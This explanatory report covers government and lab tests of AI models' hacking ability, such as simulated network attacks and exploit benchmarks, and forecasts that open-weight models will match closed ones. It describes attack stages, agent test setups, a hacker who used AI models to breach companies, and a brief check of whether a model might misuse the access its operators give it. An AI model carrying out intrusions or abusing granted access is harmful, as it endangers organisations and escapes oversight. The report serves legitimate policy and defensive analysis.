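# AI Hacking Capability and the Forecast That Open-Weight Models Will Match It Within a Year

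## What counts as hacking, what open weights are, and who tests models

Hacking means gaining access to, or control over, a computer system without the owner's permission. Until recently this took a skilled person, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the work. In spring 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level exercises, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Two years later AISI gave one model access to a simulated company network, and the model took over the whole network without human help.

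Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, is a closed model, which means people can use it only through Anthropic's own service, where the company can watch for misuse and block it. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. In spring 2026 many people predicted that open-weight models would match the hacking skill of the best closed models within about a year.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and intrusions

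A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working program or input that uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have. Many flaws only make a program crash, and an expert may need to do much more work to turn that crash into control of the machine. Software makers issue patches to correct the flaws they learn of, but an organisation remains exposed until it installs them.

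An intrusion into a company's network usually goes through several stages. The attacker first gains access to one machine, often with a stolen password, a deceptive email or an unpatched flaw. The attacker then learns what else is on the network, acquires wider permissions and moves to other machines. In the last stage, the attacker carries out the goal of the attack, such as copying customer records or locking up enough computers to demand a ransom. An attacker who is good at each stage separately may still fail to complete the whole sequence, and much of the testing described below depends on the difference between these two abilities.

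### How a test run works

A language model on its own only produces text. To test it for hacking, testers connect it to a harness, which is software that runs the model's text as commands on a computer and returns the computer's response to the model. This loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or uses up its allowance. A model working in this loop is called an agent. The computer has the ordinary security tools that professionals use when a company hires them to probe its defences. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a recent AISI comparison in which both models ran in the same agent setup, with the tools of Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testers, and no internet connection.

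AISI noted that it had explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and had given it the network access to do so. Such tests therefore measure what a model can do when someone asks it to attack, not whether it would attack unasked.

Every attempt has a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may read and write. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on many of its shorter tasks, 50 million on harder ones, and 100 million on simulated networks. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. A score therefore measures a model's performance at a particular budget, and an attacker who allows more tokens than the testers did might get better results than the published score.

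Testers repeat each task because a model does not produce the same text every time. AISI usually gives a model five attempts at a short task and ten at a simulated network, though some older models had more attempts at small budgets and fewer at large ones. The headline figure is normally the average, which shows how dependable the model is. For some purposes the best attempt is more informative, because an attacker who can try ten times needs to succeed only once.

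Scoring is automatic. In the simplest design, testers hide a string of characters, the "flag", where the model can reach it only by breaking in, and a program checks whether the model has returned the right string. On a simulated network, the score is the number of steps completed along a planned route. This keeps human judgement out of the marking, but the score gives little indication of why a run failed. A model that stalls halfway through a network may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, says that its step counts cannot separate these two explanations.

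Two further choices by the testers affect the result. One is elicitation, the effort they put into getting a model's best performance, for example by improving the harness. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The other is whether to test models with their safeguards on, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans that developers use to prevent misuse. When AISI and its US counterpart tested a Chinese model in July 2026, they compared it with American closed models whose system-level safeguards they had switched off (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The public versions of those American models have the safeguards on, so an ordinary customer would probably get less hacking help from them than the scores suggest.

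### Three kinds of test

Narrow cyber tasks are self-contained problems that each test one skill and have a checkable answer. Many take the form of "capture the flag" exercises, a type of puzzle that human security specialists have long used for training and competition. AISI has 96 such tasks and uses 70 of them when it wants to compare new models with old ones. They cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites, and breaking cryptography. AISI sorts the 70 by the experience a person would need:

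| Level | Experience a person would need | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Success here is evidence that a model has the component skills of an attacker, but only weak evidence that it could carry out an attack, because someone has already isolated the problem and guaranteed that it has a solution.

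A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole attack, step by step. The range that comes up most often is AISI's "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments, with a 32-step attack route. AISI estimates that a human expert would take roughly 20 hours to complete it. The exercise begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, so it leaves out the first stage of a real intrusion. It also has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its builders deliberately included a route that works. AISI therefore concludes only that a model that completes the range can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. AISI has since built ranges with some defences. One of them, according to Faisal, simulates a small company that follows baseline security guidance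 and runs antivirus software on every machine.

The third kind of test uses real software and requires a model to find vulnerabilities, write exploits for them, or both. These are different abilities, and a test may cover only one. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, supplies the vulnerability and measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit. Its 41 tasks are all based on flaws from after 2023 in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The score rises through milestones. Reproducing a crash is near the bottom, and the top is running any code the attacker likes, which UK AISI and CAISI describe as the most severe outcome. A high score is good evidence of skill against code that people rely on. It is not evidence that the model would have found the flaws itself, and 41 flaws in one component are a narrow basis for conclusions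 about software in general. Tests of discovery have the opposite limitation, because a model may find many flaws that nobody can turn into a working attack.

### Open and closed models

A language model's weights are the very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model's output is good. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, explains that the weights effectively make up the model, so anyone with a copy of them can run it without the developer. Some models are far too large to run on a home computer, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

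Open-weight models can come with licence conditions. The newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that Moonshot published the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, under a restrictive licence. Such a licence may well deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who has already downloaded the weights.

AISI lists several benefits of publishing weights. An organisation can run the model on its own machines, so that no data goes back to the provider, and pay only for the computing. It can also adapt the model to a particular job, and build on it without worrying that the provider will alter or retire it. Some AI safety research, including work by one of AISI's own teams, requires direct access to the weights.

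The same openness creates the risk. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, improve the safeguards when someone finds a way round them, ban users, or withdraw the model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and a companion model, Fable 5, in June 2026 and soon shut both down when the US government cut off access for foreign nationals. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* summarises the dispute. Nobody could have shut down an open-weight model in this way. Even if the developer deletes the original file, people who have downloaded the weights can still copy them, pass them on and run them on private systems that no one else can see.

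The closed frontier is the set of the most capable closed models available to testers on a given date. The lag is the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs comparably on the same test. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar capability becomes available without the same safeguards.

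### Who runs the tests

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It started by asking chatbots questions, moved on to capture-the-flag exercises, and then built its ranges as the models improved. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI has published several assessments of Chinese models, which cover more than hacking. Its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, also covered software engineering, scientific knowledge and political censorship. The two bodies tested Kimi K3 jointly.

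The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on defending themselves and runs Cyber Essentials, a scheme of basic protections against common online threats. Its evidence on real attacks is a useful check on what AISI finds in simulations.

AI companies also test their own models and publish the results in documents called system cards. They know their models best and can test them before anyone else. They also have a commercial interest in how the results look, so even a smaller government test of the same model is useful.

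### The models and their dates

Twelve models recur in the evidence, and their release dates mark different kinds of events. The date for Mythos Preview is that of its announcement, and Anthropic restricts who may use its Mythos models. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to programmers a day after the launch announced in its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol began as a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in phases, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached paying subscribers and programmers on the same day, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

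| Model | Developer | Release | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 (announced) | No |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | About April 2026 | Yes, by July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | No |
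| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | Yes, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | Yes, late July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 (phased) | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | Yes, early November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | No |

The date for DeepSeek V4-Pro is inferred from AISI, which puts it five months after Opus 4.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, counts 4.3 months between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, which is consistent with their February and June dates.

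Moonshot's two models each have two release dates, because the company first offers a model through its own service, as a closed developer would, and publishes the weights later. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried that model on its launch day, 23 October, when Moonshot AI was promising in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. The developer loses control of a model only when the weights are published. For both models the gap between the dates is about two weeks or less, which is short compared with a lag measured in months but could decide a close case.

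## Turning the one-year forecast into claims that can be checked

The forecast that open-weight models would catch up within about a year is a loose summary of several predictions that different people made between April and December 2026. The predictions covered different models, skills and dates, and some were not about open-weight models.

### The forecasts

The earliest of these forecasts appeared on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security firm Corridor and a former head of security at Facebook, said there was "something like six months before the open-weight models catch up" in finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Six months from then is early October. Stamos expected that every ransomware gang would then be able to find and weaponise flaws at minimal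 cost and without leaving traces for the police. Stamos works for a security vendor, but his forecast is unusually clear about which skill and which kind of model it covers.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, responded to the announcement the same week in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. The article described a delay of 6 to 18 months between a closed lab having a capability and someone reproducing it in the open. Lambert was writing about AI in general, and welcomed the delay as a reasonable balance between safety and a healthy open ecosystem. On hacking, Lambert asked whether open models really keep up at a lag of six to nine months or do so only in other areas of coding, but did not make a forecast. Lambert thought open models could stay fairly close to the frontier in narrow coding work, even while falling further behind overall, but did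 not know how much specialist knowledge had gone into training Mythos.

The forecast dates also depend on whether Lambert's delay of 6 to 18 months starts when a closed lab has a capability or when it later announces it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes from the model's system card that Anthropic had Mythos Preview ready for internal use in late February. Counting from February gives a window of August 2026 to August 2027, and counting from the announcement moves it to October 2026 to October 2027.

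Blockchain News' *Mythos Cyber Capabilities* summarises a social media post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. According to the summary, Mollick wrote that only three companies seemed to have this level of capability, and that Chinese models, possibly open-weight ones, could reach it within nine months. Nine months from the announcement ends in early January 2027. The summary is a weak source for the exact wording, since the same article describes a model named Mythos as hypothetical. Even so, it is important that Mollick said "could" and treated open weights as a possibility.

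The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, took an estimate that Chinese AI was about seven months behind American AI and added seven months to the release dates of two Anthropic models. It wrote that adversaries could match Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos Preview by November 2026 "or sooner", to allow for Anthropic's internal use before release. The seven-month estimate is for general ability, and IAPS applied it to hacking without measuring that gap separately. IAPS was also writing about rival states, which could use a closed Chinese model just as well as an open one.

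On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said the company expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The announcement warned that these companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse. It does not mention open weights, although people have cited it as a forecast about open models. Anthropic was also promoting a new security product in the same text, though it knew better than any outsider how it had built Mythos Preview.

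In the latest forecast, which Martin reported AISI citing on 8 December, NCSC judged open-weight models "likely" to reach the level of the current closed frontier during 2027. NCSC's assessment team, which produced *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, uses the British intelligence community's probability scale, on which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75%. That leaves a chance of roughly 25 to 45% that open-weight models will not reach that level in 2027.

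| Forecaster | Made in | Skill | Who or what would have it | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos | April 2026 | Finding flaws | Open-weight models | About October 2026 |
| Lambert | April 2026 | AI capabilities in general | Open models | August 2026 to October 2027, depending on the starting point |
| Mollick | Spring 2026 | Hacking at Mythos level | Chinese models, possibly open-weight | About January 2027 |
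| IAPS | Spring 2026 | Hacking at Mythos level | Rival states | November 2026 or sooner |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | "Mythos-class" models | Many other AI companies | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| NCSC | By December 2026 | The closed frontier of the time | Open-weight models | During 2027 |

Other warnings from the same months give no date that can be checked. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said of AI's effect on hacking and defence, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Martin (2026) recalls that alert in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. AISI thought open models could "soon" have skills similar to those of Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. The chief executive of Securin, a security vendor, told the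 trade publication SC Media in *More Mythos-like models are coming* that "What’s frontier this month is open-weight in a few weeks", which is far quicker than any measured lag.

### Which closed model is the target

Mollick and IAPS had a fixed target, the ability of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's target, "Mythos-class", is vaguer because the company did not say what a model must do to qualify. NCSC's target is the frontier at the time of its judgement, and the frontier moved at least twice in the autumn, with GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra.

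Whether the forecast comes true can depend on whether open-weight models are measured against a fixed target or a moving one. If they stay exactly seven months behind closed models, they will reach any fixed level of capability seven months after closed models do, but they will never catch up with the closed models of the day. Two people may therefore agree on every measurement in December 2026 while one says that open models "have caught up" and the other says that they "are still behind".

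A fixed target also makes the one-year forecast less bold than it sounds. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at 6 to 7 months on a different index. With any of these lags, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview before April 2027, so the forecast could fail only if the lag grew. It might well grow, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing, and the past lags measured how long open-weight models took to match smaller jumps. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the larger ones.

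A target also needs a rule for what counts as matching it. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate network test, in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so an open-weight model that succeeded once or five times in ten attempts could be equally good. It would be safer to compare both completed attacks and average progress, preferably on more than one network, than to require the same number of completed attacks.

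### Another company, or anyone with a copy

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which it announced sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported, and did better than Mythos Preview on a set of capture-the-flag tasks. If the forecast had been only that others would have this capability, it would have come true in April, before Anthropic published its version. Anthropic instead forecast that "many" companies would have it, but didn't specify how many.

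None of this gave anonymous criminals the capability, because OpenAI could still monitor and ban its customers. Anthropic's worry about releases without safeguards applies equally to open weights and to a company that sells access to a closed model but does little to police it. A forecast about Chinese models could also come true without an open-weight release, since a Chinese developer could build a model as good as Mythos Preview and keep it private. In that case, IAPS would have been right about the national security risk, but Stamos would have been wrong about ransomware gangs.

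The relevant date for an open-weight forecast is the day the developer publishes the weights. Testers often report their results weeks later, so using the date of a test report would make the lag look longer than it was.

Publishing a model's weights does not mean everyone can run it. In Interconnects, Lambert roughly estimates that a model of about 8 trillion parameters, a guess at the likely size of Mythos, would need around 100 high-end graphics processors, at about $10,000 a day. Lambert concludes that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. Whether anyone can download the model is still the better test for a forecast, because it has a clear date, but the cost of running the model affects how much harm follows.

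### What counts as dangerous

The forecasters mostly left this word undefined, but the AI companies have had to define it in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that set precautions for certain levels of capability. The versions described here date from 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The higher level, "Critical", includes a model that can find and build working exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while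 it develops a Critical one.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a "critical capability level" for cyber uplift. A model reaches this level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Because the level is defined by expected harm, a test score alone cannot show that a model has reached it. Someone must also judge who would use the model, against whom, and how much they could have done without it.

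Anthropic set no formal threshold. In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, with examples such as finding chains of previously unknown flaws and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. It suggested tiered access as a possible response, which is what Project Glasswing provides. In June 2026, the company said in the Glasswing announcement that it could not yet offer Mythos-level capability to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. In practice, Anthropic treated a model as too dangerous for general release when the available safeguards were too weak for its capabilities, so the standard depends on the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic also assessed Mythos Preview for the risk that it might misuse the access its own operators give it, but that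 risk has little to do with criminals downloading weights.

These definitions do not match the tests exactly. The Last Ones has no defenders, so completing it does not show that a model can beat "reasonably" defended targets, the first route to OpenAI's High level. Tests on real software are closer to the second route. The High level is also an awkward way to check the spring 2026 forecast. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. By July, AISI had found the open-weight GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex on narrow cyber tasks, but few of the people alarmed by Mythos Preview would have accepted GLM-5.2 as the model they had in mind.

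Whether open-weight models have caught up can also depend on whether a test measures finding flaws or exploiting them. GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common type of website flaw in a test by the security vendor Semgrep. But Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. Stamos's forecast was about "bug finding", but its predicted consequence, ransomware gangs weaponising the bugs, also requires the ability to exploit them.

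Some people doubt that Mythos Preview itself was dangerous in practice. According to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence in June, these skeptics argue that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most dramatic predictions. It is weaker evidence about open-weight models, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with monitoring and account bans that a downloaded model would not have.

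There is also evidence for setting the bar for dangerous capability much lower than Mythos Preview. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes a report by OALABS Research on a single hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both weaker than Mythos Preview, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. According to Lawfare, attackers cannot simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, but such models already speed up the work of experts. If that counts as dangerous, open-weight models already meet the lower bar.

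### Four versions of the forecast

Four narrower claims cover most of what the forecasters meant. The deadline is one year after the announcement of Mythos Preview for A and B, and the end of NCSC's forecast year for C. No forecaster gave a date for D, so the twelve months in the table are a convention, chosen to give attackers time to adopt a new model.

| Version | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
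| A | An open-weight model matches the closed frontier of spring 2026 on simulated network attacks | 7 April 2027 |
| B | An open-weight model matches the closed frontier of spring 2026 at exploit development | 7 April 2027 |
| C | An open-weight model matches the closed frontier of December 2026 | 31 December 2027 |
| D | Open-weight models measurably increase attacks in the real world | Twelve months after A or B comes true |

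For A, the closed frontier means Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The most direct evidence would be an open-weight model completing The Last Ones at least once and getting about as far on average as those models did, with the same number of attempts and the same token budget. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the best model before it, averaged 16. Matching a later closed model on harder networks would also count, provided that model was at least as good as Mythos Preview. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, with Mythos 5 representing the closed frontier of June. A single success on one network, without similar results elsewhere, would leave A in doubt.

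Version B needs a different test, because a model can cross a badly configured network with stolen passwords and known flaws and still be unable to write a difficult exploit. The obvious candidate is ExploitBench, which is built on flaws in Chrome. CAISI reported that in July Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. An open-weight model would have to close most of that gap. The figure of 20 may be slightly too high a standard for matching the best models of the spring, since GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by July, according to SC Media. The fair comparison is with the scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Results on other software would make the conclusion more reliable. A model that is good only at detecting flaws would not satisfy B.

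Version C fixes the target of NCSC's forecast as the closed models that outside testers could use in December 2026. It excludes models that companies have kept to themselves, because nobody outside a company can check an open-weight model against those. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, is a fairly sharp test of C. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both compromised it, and neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro has, according to Martin. An open-weight model that compromised Zero Energy by the end of 2027 would meet the network half of C, and comparable results at exploit development would meet the other half. Checking C also depends on testers continuing to run the same tests. If AISI moves on to harder networks, it will need to test the December 2026 models on them too to keep the comparison.

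Evidence for D has to come from outside the laboratory and will be harder to interpret. A rise in attacks is necessary but not enough, because exploitation was already getting faster before any open-weight model had the skills of Mythos Preview. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026, according to Zero Day Clock figures that IAPS cites. To support D, attacks would have to increase faster than that earlier trend, and soon after the publication of a capable open-weight model. Martin reported that in early November 2026 experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly discovered flaws, which provides a rough baseline.

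Investigators would then have to connect the increase to open-weight models, since criminals also use closed ones. The developer of a closed model may have records of what an attacker asked for, but there may be none if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private machine, which was part of Stamos's worry. The best evidence would be files that attackers leave behind, like the working directory OALABS used to reconstruct its hacker's campaign. The attacks themselves may not look unusual. In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions mainly by improving existing methods. Better statistics would help, and IAPS has called for a US Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect them. Without them, D could be true for some time before anyone could show it.

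## Reading scores on single hacking tasks

AISI has given the same narrow cyber tasks to successive generations of models, so the results are one of the longest records of how AI hacking skill has grown. High scores on these isolated tasks cannot prove any of the four versions of the forecast. The scores are more useful for measuring how quickly closed models improve, and therefore how much open-weight models must improve to catch up.

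### What a percentage means

Before April 2025 no model could complete a task at the expert level, the highest of the four in AISI's suite. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

That figure is an average over many tasks, with five attempts at each. A model would score roughly 73% if it always solved 73% of the tasks and never solved the rest, or if it had a 73% chance of solving each one. The difference matters to an attacker because trying again helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. Real models probably fall between these extremes. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI on software work, reports on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

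Scores also depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview had up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at an expert task, twenty times the 2.5 million that AISI allows when it compares models over several years. If its 73% is higher than a score from the smaller budget, the extra tokens, rather than greater skill, may explain some or all of the difference.

### How a time horizon works

A percentage score depends on how many easy tasks the testers included, and it cannot rise above 100. Testers therefore often convert scores into a time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a stated reliability.

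They start by finding out how long each task takes a person. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, over a third of the tasks have times from experts whom AISI observed, and the rest have times that experts estimated. The testers then run the model several times on every task and fit a curve to the results, with human time along the bottom and the model's success rate up the side. The usual curve is logistic:

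P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log2 t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human. A higher a means the model does better on tasks of every length, and a higher b means its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, doubling the time from 10 to 20 minutes has the same effect on the odds of success as doubling it from 4 to 8 hours.

The last step is to find the task length at which the curve passes through the chosen reliability. For 80%, the exponential term has to equal 1/4, which makes a − b log2 t equal to ln 4, or about 1.39. The horizon is then

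log2 t80 = (a − ln 4) / b

For 50% the exponential term equals 1, so log2 t50 is simply a / b.

For GPT-5, for example, METR originally estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). With t in minutes, those figures give an a of about 4.0 and a b of about 0.57. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The 50% horizon is more than five times the 80% horizon, so anyone comparing published horizons needs to check that they use the same reliability.

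Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, traces the method to item response theory, a branch of statistics for analysing exams in which a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between their ability and the question's difficulty. METR's innovation was to measure difficulty by how long the task takes a human. METR fits a logistic curve. AISI does not state its formula, but it probably uses something similar, since it says it estimates the horizon from success rates across the whole suite and it compares the resulting trend with METR's.

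AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The 16 minutes is how long the experts take, not how long the model works. METR finds that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of experts. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) takes its human times from teams in a hacking contest, and its estimate changes with the share of top teams counted as experts. Faster experts make every task look shorter, which lowers the model's horizon even though its abilities are the same. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to each task. METR therefore suggests thinking of a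 two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer rather than for someone who already knows the project.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, at 80% reliability and counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. (A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers.)

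A time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. Under the November estimate, that factor is about 2.8, so a 16-minute horizon would reach 45 minutes after a year. Under the faster February estimate, the factor is about 5.9, and the same horizon would reach 94 minutes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

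AISI based its February estimate on few models. It had studied more than 30 AI systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the trend includes only those that were the most capable of their time. When AISI left out each of these models in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model can explain the change from 8 months to 4.7. The choice of period might explain some of it, but AISI does not give the starting date for its November estimate.

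The estimated doubling time can depend heavily on the period measured. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon on the same software tasks doubled every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023, but every 89 days if it starts in 2024. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about 7 months. For a closer comparison with its own work, AISI calculated an 80% doubling time from METR's results since late 2024 and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview, or 4.0 months with it.

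METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. Faisal adds that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. AISI appears not to have published a newer doubling time for hacking. The December results in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) come from a simulated network, whereas AISI based its time horizons only on narrow tasks.

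Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, also estimated hacking ability by testing models and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's estimate of the doubling time as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex reached a horizon of about three hours at 50% reliability with 2 million tokens.

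| Source | Skill | Period of the trend | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Not stated | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters, July 2025 | Hacking | Not stated | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
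| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR, November 2026, in Faisal | Software | Not stated | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

All of these estimates have the horizon doubling within months, and all except AISI's figure from November 2025 imply at least a fourfold increase over a year. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the groups use much the same method on many of the same models, and METR's software suite includes some cybersecurity tasks. The differences between the estimates also compound over time. From the same starting point, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would after two years be more than five times as long as one that doubles every 5.7 months.

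If open-weight models stay six months behind, the best closed model's horizon will be about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model's with a doubling time of 8 months, and about 2.4 times as long with a doubling time of 4.7 months. So the difference in ability could grow even if the lag in months stays constant or shrinks a little.

### Errors in the human times

Everything above depends on how long the tasks take humans, and many of those times are estimates. AISI observed only a few people on its six longest tasks, each of which takes an expert eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of that length.

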